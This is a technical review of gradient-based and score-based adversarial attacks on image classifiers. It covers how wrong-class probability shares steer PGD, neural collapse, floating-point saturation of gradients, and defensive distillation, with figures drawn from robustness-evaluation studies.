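
SPAT leads standard adversarial training by 11.6 points under PGD but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Even with 100 steps, PGD leaves SPAT at 58.11% accuracy, while FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, lowers it to 48.54%.

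Even the 1.2-point difference is doubtful. Standard adversarial training scored 46.90% under AutoAttack but 45.73% under 100-step PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so differences of about a point in this table mean little. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, SPAT scored 60.44% under 100-step PGD, 55.60% under the margin-loss attack and 54.92% under AutoAttack. On that network, SPAT was 1.5 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack and slightly behind it under the margin-loss attack, but the TRADES figures were copied from another paper.

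The reweighting has its own effect under PGD. In a separate experiment, removing it from both parts of the loss lowered accuracy from 59.56% to 54.58%, but that experiment used only the 20-step attack, which overstates SPAT's robustness the most.

### Attacks that see only scores

Some attackers can't compute gradients but can submit images to a classifier and read the probabilities it returns. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied whether such attackers should pick a target class, and if so, which one.

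Tariolle and Yger used three attacks. SimBA changes the image along one direction at a time and keeps the change if p_y falls. Square Attack does much the same with randomly placed square patches. Its usual objective is the margin loss, but they gave it cross-entropy because the margin loss already steers toward the runner-up and would have hidden the effect they were looking for. Bandits uses the scores to estimate the gradient and then follows the estimate.

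Each attack ran in three modes. The first was the ordinary untargeted attack. The second began untargeted, then switched to targeting whichever wrong class was most probable at that point and kept that target to the end. The third targeted from the start the class that the untargeted attack had ended in with the same random seed. Tariolle and Yger call this mode the oracle, since a real attacker couldn't know that class in advance. Three attacks in three modes on five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each, make 4,500 runs. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255, and each attack had up to 10,000 iterations, or 5,000 for Bandits.

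Switching helped most on ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded against that model, including a further test that targeted a random wrong class.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Switch to the leader | Oracle target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% | 14% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% | not tested |

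An attack that commits to a randomly chosen wrong class does much worse than an untargeted attack, so committing to a class doesn't help by itself.

The attacker hardly needs to explore before choosing a target class, either. Aiming at the clean image's runner-up class from the start succeeded on 79% of images with SimBA and 96% with Square Attack, compared with 80% and 96% for the switching method. Five exploratory steps raised Square Attack's success rate to 99%, a difference of three images. Switching anywhere between the 5th and the 500th iteration did not significantly change the results. On ResNet-50, SimBA always locked onto the clean image's runner-up, while Square Attack did so in 64% of runs because its patches disturb the ranking more.

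A class can be a good target even if the untargeted attack would have ended in a different one. With SimBA and Square Attack, the locked class matched the untargeted attack's end class in 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the model and attack. This is far better than chance with 999 wrong classes, but the runner-up still works better as a target than as a prediction of the end class. Comparing the runner-up with random targets also doesn't show whether it beats other likely classes, and the third or fourth most probable class might have worked nearly as well.

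On the other four models the gains were smaller. Square Attack already succeeded on every image, so it could not improve. SimBA's success rate rose from 46% to 52% on a vision transformer and by one to five points on the remaining three. On two adversarially trained models, none of the modes differed significantly. Attacks on those models tended either to succeed within 100 iterations or to fail after using the whole budget, so there were few cases where a better target could change the outcome.

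These results are evidence about the objective more than about the gradient, because SimBA and Square Attack propose changes at random and use the objective only to decide which to keep. With an untargeted objective, they keep any change that lowers p_y, whichever wrong class gains. One accepted change may raise the probability of a spaniel and the next that of a terrier, so the progress is spread over several classes. Tariolle and Yger call this drift. After 500 SimBA iterations on ResNet-50, the untargeted perturbations had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the oracle's perturbation, against 0.87 after a switch to a target class. Part of that gap is built in, because the switched attack and the oracle both aim at a class, and often at the same one. PGD moves along the weighted mixture instead of relying on random proposals, so if the runner-up has most of the weight, PGD already does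 much of what the switch does for a random search.

Comparing the losses supports this reading. With a budget of 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.0% with cross-entropy and a switch. With the margin loss it succeeded on 98.7%, and adding a switch made no difference because this loss already steers the attack toward the runner-up class.

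Bandits is the closest of the three to PGD, and neither switching nor the oracle target improved it, as one would expect if an estimated gradient already supplies the direction. Over all five models, it succeeded on 37% of images untargeted, 34% with a switch and 35% with the oracle target. Other possible explanations weaken this evidence. The class Bandits locked onto matched the oracle class in only 5 to 21% of runs, so the early leader was usually not where the attack ended up. That could explain why switching didn't help, but not why the oracle target didn't help either. The gradient estimates may have been too noisy for any target to matter. Running PGD itself in the same three modes on the same images would directly test whether the gradient already supplies the direction.

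### The most probable class and the nearest one

An attack with a limit on its size needs the nearest boundary, and the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave the distance for a linear classifier:

distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / |∇(z_k − z_y)|

The numerator is how far class k trails, and the denominator is how fast that gap can close as the input moves. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 logits and its pairwise gradient has length 1, while a third class trails by 3 logits and its gradient has length 3. The runner-up is then 2 units away, and the third class is 1 unit away.

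Cross-entropy can still lead to the right class here. The shares of the two classes are 0.73 and 0.27, but multiplying each by the length of its pairwise direction gives contributions of 0.73 and 0.81. If the two directions are at right angles, an attack along the gradient reaches the third class first. A forecast based on the probabilities alone would be wrong, but comparing the gradients corrects it.

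If the third class trails by 5 logits instead of 3, it is still nearer than the runner-up, at 1.67 units against 2, but its share falls to 0.05 and its contribution to 0.14. The attack moves toward the runner-up, whose lead over the third class grows along the way. With a limit of 1.8 units, the attack stops just short of the runner-up's boundary, even though it could have reached the third class within that limit. It misses this adversarial example because a class's share falls exponentially with its logit gap, while its distance grows only in proportion to the gap.

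The example shows that an untargeted attack isn't equivalent to running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result, although Hou and colleagues cite an argument that it is a more efficient way to do the same thing. Attacking every class in turn, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls the best case, would have found the third class.

The DeepFool attack uses the distance formula to estimate how far the input is from the boundary with each other class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats with fresh gradients until the predicted class changes. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it may not find the smallest perturbation. On the networks they tested, its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method. Choosing the nearest class doesn't fully explain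 this difference, since DeepFool also takes several steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one.

The ranking of classes by distance also depends on how the size of the change is limited. The distances so far divided each gap by the Euclidean length of its gradient. When the limit is a maximum change of ε per pixel value, the gap should be divided by the sum of the absolute gradient values instead, because the attacker can change every pixel value by ε at once. Suppose the runner-up's gradient of length 1 consists of 100 pixel values of 0.1 each. Their sum is 10, so closing a gap of 2 requires an ε of 0.2. If the third class's gradient of length 3 is nonzero for only one pixel value, its sum is 3, and closing a gap of 3 requires an ε of 1. The third class was nearer in Euclidean distance, but under the pixel limit the runner-up is nearer by a factor of five.

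### Taking signs of a mixed gradient

If the logits are linear, taking the sign of the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's gives the best possible step toward that class under a per-pixel limit. PGD takes the sign of a weighted mixture of these directions, so its step can favor the most probable wrong class more or less than that class's weight in the mixture suggests.

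In the three-class example, which again uses features in place of pixels, A's pairwise direction is (−0.866, −1.5), so its signs are (−1, −1). The mixture has the same signs whenever A's share is above one half. At a share of 0.51, the gradient itself points almost straight down, but taking signs turns its small horizontal component into a full step, so the result is the same as in an attack on A alone.

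With more pixels, a minor class can determine which way the attack moves some of them. In an example with four pixel values, the leader has a share of 0.8 and a pairwise direction of (1, 1, 1, 1), and the other class has a share of 0.2 and a direction of (−6, −2, −2, −2). The mixture is (−0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so the other class's large gradient at the first pixel value makes the attack move that value against the leader. The leader gains 2 logits per unit of movement instead of the 4 it would gain from an attack aimed at it alone, and the other class gains nothing. A sign step moves every pixel value equally far, so it changes a value where the classes nearly cancel as much as one where they all agree.

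This is why step 4 multiplies the actual sign step with each pairwise direction instead of comparing distances. The products predict which class PGD will move toward, whereas the distances predict which class an ideal attack would choose. If the two predictions differ, the image is a good candidate for a targeted attack on the nearer class.

### What loyalty to the first leader costs

Yamamura and colleagues measured how often the most probable wrong class changes during an attack. They compared Auto-PGD with their own attack, which combines each new gradient with the previous search direction and makes larger moves. The most probable wrong class changed at least once on 42.47% of images with their attack, compared with 1.36% with Auto-PGD.

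Where both attacks succeeded, they ended with different leading classes on only 6.18% of images. On a further 0.68% of all images, only the newer attack succeeded, and in 96.14% of those cases Auto-PGD had been moving toward a different class. The first leading class is therefore nearly always good enough. With five starting points each, the newer attack succeeded more often than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models, usually by about one percentage point or less, though by six points on the model from *MMA Training*.

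In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, from the same research group, counted how many different wrong classes became the most probable during an attack. They modified the attack to move further between steps, and this number rose. On most of 30 robust models, the modified attack brought measured robust accuracy about 0.4 to 0.9 points below Auto-PGD's figure. It beat Auto-PGD on all ten ImageNet models, which have more classes to try. Neither study varied the most probable wrong class while holding the length of the moves fixed, so some of the improvement may come from searching a wider area.

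The forecast also assumes that the attack follows the gradient of the individual image. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that instead optimises a small image filter on 1,000 examples and then applies it to new images. Against a ResNet on ImageNet, 39.1% of the successful attacks were classified as "window screen", where an even spread would give each class 0.1%. With a stronger filter that changed the images more visibly, the most common class was "swing", at 20.1%, and the two filters' top five classes did not overlap. Few photographs can have had "window screen" as their second most probable class, so the filter must have determined the class in most of these cases.

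## Measuring how evenly the wrong classes share the gradient

A forecast based on the runner-up works best when one wrong class has most of the weight in the mixture. If several wrong classes have similar weights, the gradient still points away from the true class but barely favours any one of them over the rest. The wrong-class shares q_k show which case applies to an image, and three numbers summarise these shares.

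### Three measures of evenness

The largest share, q_r, is the runner-up's part of the mixture. With K classes, it ranges from 1/(K − 1), when all the wrong classes have equal weight, to 1, when one wrong class has all the weight.

Entropy takes every share into account:

H = −Σ_{k≠y} q_k log q_k

The entropy H of the wrong-class shares is zero when one wrong class has all the weight and reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) when the shares are equal. *Complement Objective Training* calls the average of H over a batch of images the complement entropy, and trains classifiers to increase it. The log-odds loss M equals H plus the share-weighted average of the logit differences z_k − z_y. In the toy example of a dog photograph, that average is −2.24 and H is 0.37, so M = −1.87.

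The effective number of wrong classes is 1/s, where s = Σ q_k² is the sum of their squared shares. If n wrong classes have equal shares and the rest have none, s is 1/n and the effective number is n. For shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, s is 0.665, so the effective number is about 1.5.

| Wrong-class shares | Largest share | Entropy (maximum) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy dog, τ = 1: 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.37 (0.69) | 1.27 |
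| Toy dog, τ = 10: 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.69 (0.69) | 1.98 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.61 (1.10) | 1.50 |
| Two at 0.50, seven near zero | 0.50 | 0.69 (2.20) | 2.00 |
| One at 0.50, eight at 0.0625 | 0.50 | 1.73 (2.20) | 3.56 |
| Nine at 0.111 | 0.11 | 2.20 (2.20) | 9.00 |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same largest share, but only the fourth is a tie. In the fifth, the leader has eight times the share of any other class, even though the entropy and effective number are both higher than in the fourth. The effective number can therefore be high even when one class leads, so reading it together with the two largest shares is safer.

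### The ideal case of equal angles

How far a given set of shares turns the gradient depends on where the prototypes lie. The calculation is exact for an idealised classifier whose K prototypes have length 1 and are all separated by the same angle, the widest possible for K vectors. The cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.11 for ten, and the prototypes sum to zero. The three-class example had this arrangement. The calculation also assumes that the features can move equally easily in every direction, that the attacker's limit is on the straight-line distance the features move, and that the attack never changes direction.

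Take two weighted sums of the prototypes, with weights a_k and b_k that each add up to zero. The product of the two sums is then

K/(K − 1) × Σ a_k b_k

The mixture has a weight of q_k on each wrong prototype and −1 on the true one. The direct route to class r, w_r − w_y, has a weight of 1 on r and −1 on the true class. The squared length of the mixture is therefore 1 + s, that of the direct route is 2, and the product of the two is 1 + q_r, all multiplied by K/(K − 1). That factor cancels in the cosine of the angle between them:

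cosine = (1 + q_r) / √(2(1 + s))

When the wrong classes have shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the cosine between the gradient and the direct route to the leading class is 0.986, an angle of about 9 degrees. The gradient is 51 and 55 degrees from the direct routes to the other two classes. The path along the gradient to the leading class's boundary equals the direct distance divided by the cosine, so it is only 1.4% longer.

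The formula also gives different angles for the two rows of the table with a largest share of 0.50. When two classes tie at 0.50, the mixture is 30 degrees from the direct route to either. When one class has 0.50 and the rest is spread over eight others, the mixture is only 20 degrees from the direct route to the leading class. The angle is smaller because the pulls of the eight weaker classes partly cancel.

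The K prototypes sum to zero, so when the shares are equal, the wrong prototypes average to −w_y/(K − 1). Subtracting w_y gives −K/(K − 1) × w_y, which points directly away from the true prototype and favors no wrong class. The path to a boundary in this direction is √(2(K − 1)/K) times as long as the direct path.

| Classes | Angle to each direct route | Path length relative to the direct route |
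|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30° | 1.15 |
| 10 | 42° | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 45° | 1.41 |

The ratio never exceeds √2, however many classes there are. An even gradient is therefore uninformative only about which wrong class to move toward, and it is still a good direction for leaving the true class. With ten classes, moving one unit along it raises every wrong class's logit, measured relative to the true class's, by 1.11. Moving one unit directly toward one wrong class raises that class's relative logit by 1.49 and those of the other wrong classes by 0.75 each.

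The difference affects whether the attack succeeds only when the limit is tight. In the ideal ten-class case, an attack on the even path misses boundaries whose direct distance is between 75% and 100% of the limit, but reaches any that are closer. With 1,000 classes, the 75% threshold falls to 71%.

### Why ties break, and how quickly

An attack that recomputes its gradient doesn't have to stay on the even path. In the ideal classifier, moving the features along the mixture changes the balance between two wrong classes j and k at the rate

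rate of change of log(q_j / q_k) = K/(K − 1) × (q_j − q_k)

The rate is zero only in an exact tie. Any lead grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger, so a tie is unstable.

But the growth can be slow. Suppose all the wrong classes are almost tied and the true class leads them by G logits. By the time the features reach the boundary, a small lead in log(q_j / q_k) has grown by a factor of exp(G/K). At p_y = 0.9, this factor is 2.6 for three classes and 1.55 for ten. For 1,000 classes it is 1.01, so the lead hardly changes. In this idealized thousand-class case, recomputing the gradient would not help an attack that follows the unsigned gradient.

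PGD's sign step can break a near-tie much faster than the raw gradient does. In the three-class example with p_y = 0.9 and shares of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, small steps along the raw gradient raise A's share only to about 0.53 at the boundary, while sign steps raise it to 0.89. In a real image, however, a tiny lead changes the sign only at pixels where the competing classes' gradients nearly cancel.

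A one-step attack from the clean image computes the gradient only once, so if the wrong classes are exactly tied, it follows the even direction for its whole budget. An iterated attack computes a new gradient after the first step, and by then the network's curvature has usually moved one wrong class ahead of the others. A random start usually breaks the tie before the first step by changing each logit a little. Several random starts may put different classes ahead, which gives the attack more than one boundary to try.

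Ordinary random starts produce only small leads. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the logits of a robust CIFAR-10 model differed by an average distance of 0.38 between uniformly random starts. If that distance is spread evenly over the ten logits, the ratio between two classes' shares typically changes by about 20% from one start to the next. This is enough to break a tie, but a class trailing by a whole logit would almost never take the lead.

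Tashiro and colleagues instead choose a random direction in logit space and take two gradient steps that push the logits that way before the attack begins. The average distance between starting points rose to 6.41, which on the same assumption changes the ratio by a factor of about 18. Two ordinary PGD steps gave a distance of only 0.43, so the gain didn't come just from moving the image. With 20 restarts and the same number of gradient computations, the new starts lowered the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 46.06% to 44.45%, and that of an ImageNet model from 43.5% to 42.3%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 points. They didn't sort images by how close the wrong classes were to a tie, so the improvement may also come from images where one wrong class was clearly the most probable but another was easier to reach.

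### A thousand classes

With many classes, the runner-up can be far more probable than any other wrong class and still have little of the weight. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.01. The runner-up's share is 0.01/0.10, a tenth of the mixture. If the remaining 0.09 is spread evenly over the other 998 classes, the runner-up is about 110 times as probable as any one of them, but those classes together have nine times its weight. The effective number of wrong classes is 92, and the entropy is 95% of its maximum.

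In the ideal classifier, those 998 small contributions almost cancel, leaving a direction close to 0.1 w_r − w_y. This direction still favors the runner-up alone among the wrong classes, but only weakly. It is 39 degrees from the direct path to the runner-up and 45 degrees from the direct path to any other wrong class. Following it makes the path to the runner-up's boundary 29% longer. Recomputing the gradient continuously reduces the extra distance only to about 27%, because the runner-up's share has risen to just 0.15 when that class overtakes the true class. A targeted attack on the runner-up would avoid most of the extra distance.

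Real classes are rarely this symmetrical. Suppose 50 dog breeds each have a share of 0.02 and their prototypes have a pairwise cosine of 0.5. The average of these prototypes has a length of 0.71, whereas the average of 50 prototypes from the ideal thousand-class arrangement has a length of 0.14. The effective number is 50 in both cases, but in the first the gradient clearly points towards dogs. The three measures don't reflect this difference because they use only the shares. If the groups of related classes are known, adding up the shares within each group can reveal it.

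The errors of ImageNet classifiers suggest that such groups are common. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, divided the 1,000 classes into artifacts, animals and a smaller remainder. A ResNet-50 chose the right class for 79% of unaltered test images and the right group for 97.7%, so about nine in ten of its errors were within the correct group. With random groups of the same sizes, group accuracy was 87.6%, so only about four in ten errors stayed within their group.

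The grouping develops early in training. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on the three real groups after 6 epochs, or passes through the training data, but took 64 epochs on the random groups. Malashin and colleagues also compared the distances between classes in feature space with their distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined as the network moved related classes apart.

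With more classes, an attack also has more chances to pursue a poor target. Yamamura and colleagues modified an attack to move further between steps. With the margin loss, measured robust accuracy was on average 0.77 points lower under this attack than under Auto-PGD on ten ImageNet models, but only 0.26 points lower on ten CIFAR-10 models. The number of classes may not be the only reason for this difference, because the ImageNet models had different architectures and the attacks on them used a smaller ε.

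### How close trained networks come to equal angles

Training tends to produce the equal-angle arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued after the training error had practically reached zero. The features of the training images in each class gathered around their class average. Measured from their common centre, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the prototypes came to point in the same directions as the averages. The researchers called this neural collapse.

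Complete collapse would make the wrong classes' shares of the gradient equal, as well as the angles. The features of a training image would lie exactly along its own class's prototype, which has the same cosine with every wrong prototype, so all the wrong logits would be equal. Papyan and colleagues noted that no two classes are then more easily confused than any other two. But Hou and colleagues' attack made a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier label more than 40% of dog images as cats, so real networks must depart meaningfully from this ideal.

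One reason is that networks approach collapse without reaching it. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small networks more than 3,900 times on three ten-class datasets. They scored how far the class averages were from the ideal arrangement, where zero is a perfect match. In the best run for each of four common training algorithms, the score levelled off between 0.14 and 0.23, 72% to 82% below its value before training. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* reports a score of about 0.05 for a small vision transformer on MNIST, but the task was much easier and the researchers got this result only after relaxing their criterion for collapse.

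The transformer in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) also switched from cross-entropy to a squared-error loss partway through training, so its score isn't directly comparable.

Small differences in angle can make the shares very uneven, because a confident classifier has large logits. Suppose two wrong prototypes in a ten-class network differ by 0.1 in their cosine with the true prototype, and an image's features lie along the true prototype. One wrong class then has about 1.5 times the share of the other at p_y = 0.9, and nearly three times at p_y = 0.9999. A network can therefore look almost collapsed and still have one wrong class that is clearly more probable than the rest.

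The training algorithm also matters, though perhaps less for attacks than it first appears. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with AdamW don't collapse, partly because their prototypes don't sum to zero. But adding the same vector to every prototype changes neither the probabilities nor the attack gradient. In the simplified model where Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of training prevents collapse, the prototypes differ from the ideal only by such a shared vector, so subtracting the average prototype makes the angles exactly equal again. Real AdamW networks may differ from the ideal in other ways.

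To check a network, one can subtract the average prototype from each prototype and compute the cosine between every pair. With ten classes there are 45 cosines, and all should be close to −0.11. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the spread of the cosines, computed without subtracting the average, as a practical measure of collapse.

Some networks can't reach equal angles because K equally spaced prototypes need at least K − 1 features. A face recognition network, for example, may have 512 features and more than 85,000 classes (*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, 2023). Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, describe the other regular shapes that can emerge when there are too few features. For much larger numbers of classes, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023),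 in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, found that training maximizes the smallest margin between any class and the rest. That doesn't require every pair of classes to be equally far apart, so some wrong classes can be closer than others even after ideal training.

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked the training images of collapsed networks, where the shares should be most even. After ten steps of untargeted PGD, they grouped the images by predicted class and averaged the features in each group. Each average pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean average for that class. They concluded that attacked features "leap" from one class to another. They had not considered this obvious, since the loss only pushes features away from the true class. If the shares had stayed even,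 the features would have ended up opposite the true prototype, 84 degrees from every wrong one.

The averaging weakens this evidence. If images from the other nine classes all ended up exactly opposite their own prototypes, their average would still point towards the tenth class, though it would be only a ninth as long. The number of images in each group is stronger evidence. The attacked images were unevenly divided among the predicted classes, and on CIFAR-100 some classes could disappear from the predictions. An attack with no preference would have produced roughly equal groups, so either small differences in the shares or the feature extractor must have favored some classes.

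Su and colleagues found no collapse on test images, which are the images used in robustness tests, even in networks that had collapsed on their training images. Adversarial training produced collapse on both clean and attacked training images, but it left test images even further from collapse than ordinary training did. TRADES, which also trains on attacked images, didn't produce collapse even on the training set. Equal angles between prototypes are therefore a poor guide to each wrong class's share of the gradient for a test image, and these shares have to be computed from the image's own logits.

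## Telling an even mixture from a vanished gradient

When PGD leaves a classifier's accuracy high, the wrong classes may have even shares of the remaining probability, so the gradient favours none of them. The classifier may instead be saturated, with p_y so close to 1 that the computer rounds part or all of the gradient to zero. Robust accuracy can look the same in both cases, but the remedies are opposite. Dividing all the logits by a large constant restores a saturated gradient but makes the shares more even, while multiplying them makes the shares less even but worsens the saturation.

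### How single precision loses the gradient

Neural networks commonly run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, with about seven significant digits. A very small number such as 10⁻²⁰ keeps all seven digits, but just below 1 the representable numbers lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Any p_y within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 therefore rounds to exactly 1, and 1 − p_y becomes zero. With one dominant wrong class, this happens when the true-class logit leads by about 17.3. In software that adds up the exponentials first, it happens at a lead of about 16.6, where the sum 1 + exp(−lead) already rounds to 1.

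The wrong-class probabilities remain nonzero at that point, since the software can store numbers as small as 3 × 10⁻⁸. Standard software computes the true-class weight, p_y − 1, separately from the wrong-class weights, p_k, so the gradient loses only its true-class part. This gives the same incomplete formula as Hou and colleagues' Lemma 1.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still takes full-sized steps, possibly in the wrong direction. The direction is wrong if the toy classifier's logits are multiplied by ten, to 40 for dog, 20 for cat and 0 for truck. Cat then has a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁹ but makes up nearly all of the mixture, so the computed direction is the cat prototype alone. Following it raises the dog logit 1.5 times as fast as the cat logit.

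In a real image, few pixel gradients would be exactly zero at this stage, so counting zeros would not reveal the fault. Adding up the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits would reveal it, because the sum should be zero but here equals the total wrong-class probability.

At larger gaps, the wrong-class terms also become zero. Single precision keeps its full accuracy down to about 10⁻³⁸, or exp(−87), and stores less accurate numbers down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, near exp(−103). Some hardware treats these less accurate numbers as zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero at a gap somewhere between 87 and 104. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started.

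*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the threshold at which the gradient vanishes completely in each of three number formats. The table lists these thresholds beside the gaps at which 1 + exp(−gap) rounds to 1.

| Number format | Gap at which the true-class term vanishes | Gap at which the whole gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|
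| Half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 744.44 |

The number 16.6 appears twice by coincidence. Yu and Xu don't discuss the range between the two columns because they write the gradient as a sum of pairwise directions. Each term contains part of the true-class gradient, and that part can't vanish while the rest of the term remains. Software that computed the gradient in that form would avoid the problem.

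### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, was meant to make networks less sensitive to small input changes, but its design also produced saturation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) describes the procedure. A first network trains at a high softmax temperature, and its output probabilities then replace the ordinary labels for a second network, which trains at the same temperature. The temperature returns to 1 when the second network is put into use.

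Distillation appeared to be an excellent defense. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, the fast gradient sign method fooled an ordinary network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at temperature 100 on fewer than 1.5%. Against another attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, distillation had cut the success rate from 97% to 0.45%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. At temperature 1, the softmax no longer shrinks them. The absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. A lead of 5 logits would become about 500, far beyond the point where the whole gradient becomes zero in single precision.

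Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by 100 again before the softmax. With that and two other small changes, the few-pixel attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against the ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They warn that the comparison isn't quite fair, since they had adjusted the attack to beat distillation, but the results give little reason to think that distillation protected the network.

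Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 and used an attack on the logits. The average distance to an adversarial example barely correlated with the temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made older attacks fail without moving the class boundaries farther from the inputs.

Saturation doesn't explain every failure against distilled networks. One version of the few-pixel attack uses the logits directly, so a vanished softmax gradient can't affect it. It failed because it treats changes in all logits as equally important, even for classes with no chance of being predicted, and distillation made those irrelevant changes much larger. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* doesn't explain why the fast gradient sign method also kept failing after the logits were divided by 100. Unusually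 even shares are an unlikely cause, since the division returns the logits to roughly their ordinary size.

### Dividing the logits as a test

Croce and Hein used the same division to diagnose a defence, a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and at each setting ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031. They recorded robust accuracy and, for correctly classified images, the fraction of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

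With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change a prediction, so the classifier was equally vulnerable at all four settings and the rescaling improved only the attack.

The divisors had to be large because this model's logits are enormous. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between its two highest logits and found values in the thousands, up to about 25,000. A gap of 10,000 has to be divided by about 100 before any part of the gradient stops rounding to zero in single precision, and by about 600 before the true-class term does.

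Another warning sign is identical robust accuracy at different step sizes, since an attack that is really moving the input should give at least slightly different results. Croce and Hein's full results include seven attacks on the same model: PGD at three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and Auto-PGD. Cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 78.94% in all seven cases, while the margin loss gave between about 40% and 42%. On another model in the same tables, cross-entropy left accuracy at around 86% in every case, while the margin loss lowered it to 1.9% or less.

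Attacks that work with logit differences avoid saturation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its attack, FAB, returns exactly the same image when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. PGD with cross-entropy has no such guarantee, whether the logits are scaled up or down. When *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) rescaled a model's logits by factors from a thousandth to a thousand, the accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

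### Nineteen robust models

Logits can also be too small for a cross-entropy attack to work well. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues found examples of both extremes among 19 CIFAR-10 models that various groups had trained to resist attacks. They attacked each model with 100 steps of Auto-PGD at ε = 8/255, using several losses, including the DLR loss, a version of the margin loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

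They first left out the two models with almost no real robustness and compared the errors of the other 17. Under attack, all 17 models classified 3,319 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and all 17 misclassified 2,471. Some models but not all misclassified the remaining 4,210. Birds, cats, deer and dogs were mostly vulnerable, while horses and the four vehicle classes were often still classified correctly. The models often confused familiar pairs such as cats and dogs, but also deer with frogs and deer with birds, in both directions. Differently trained networks thus share many likely wrong classes.

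Four of the 19 models had unusual outputs. For these four, a standard cross-entropy attack overstated robustness by more than seven points compared with stronger attacks. The table shows their robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with four losses, including Jitter, which Schwinn and colleagues designed in response.

| Model | Unusual property | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
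| Mustafa et al. | Very large logits | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard | Logits near zero | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang et al. | Logits near zero | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Ding et al. | High confidence | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |

The models by Mustafa and by Ding gave their top class an average probability of 0.948, compared with 0.666 for the more typical models. The models by Jin and Rinard and by Pang gave no class a probability above 0.51.

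A model can be highly confident without being saturated. A probability of 0.948 corresponds to a gap of only a few logits, far short of 17. On Ding's model, cross-entropy was a stronger attack than the margin loss or DLR, which would be unlikely if its gradient had vanished. The choice of wrong class seems to matter more than saturation on this model. The DLR attack never changed a prediction to car or truck, while the Jitter attack reached a wider range of classes.

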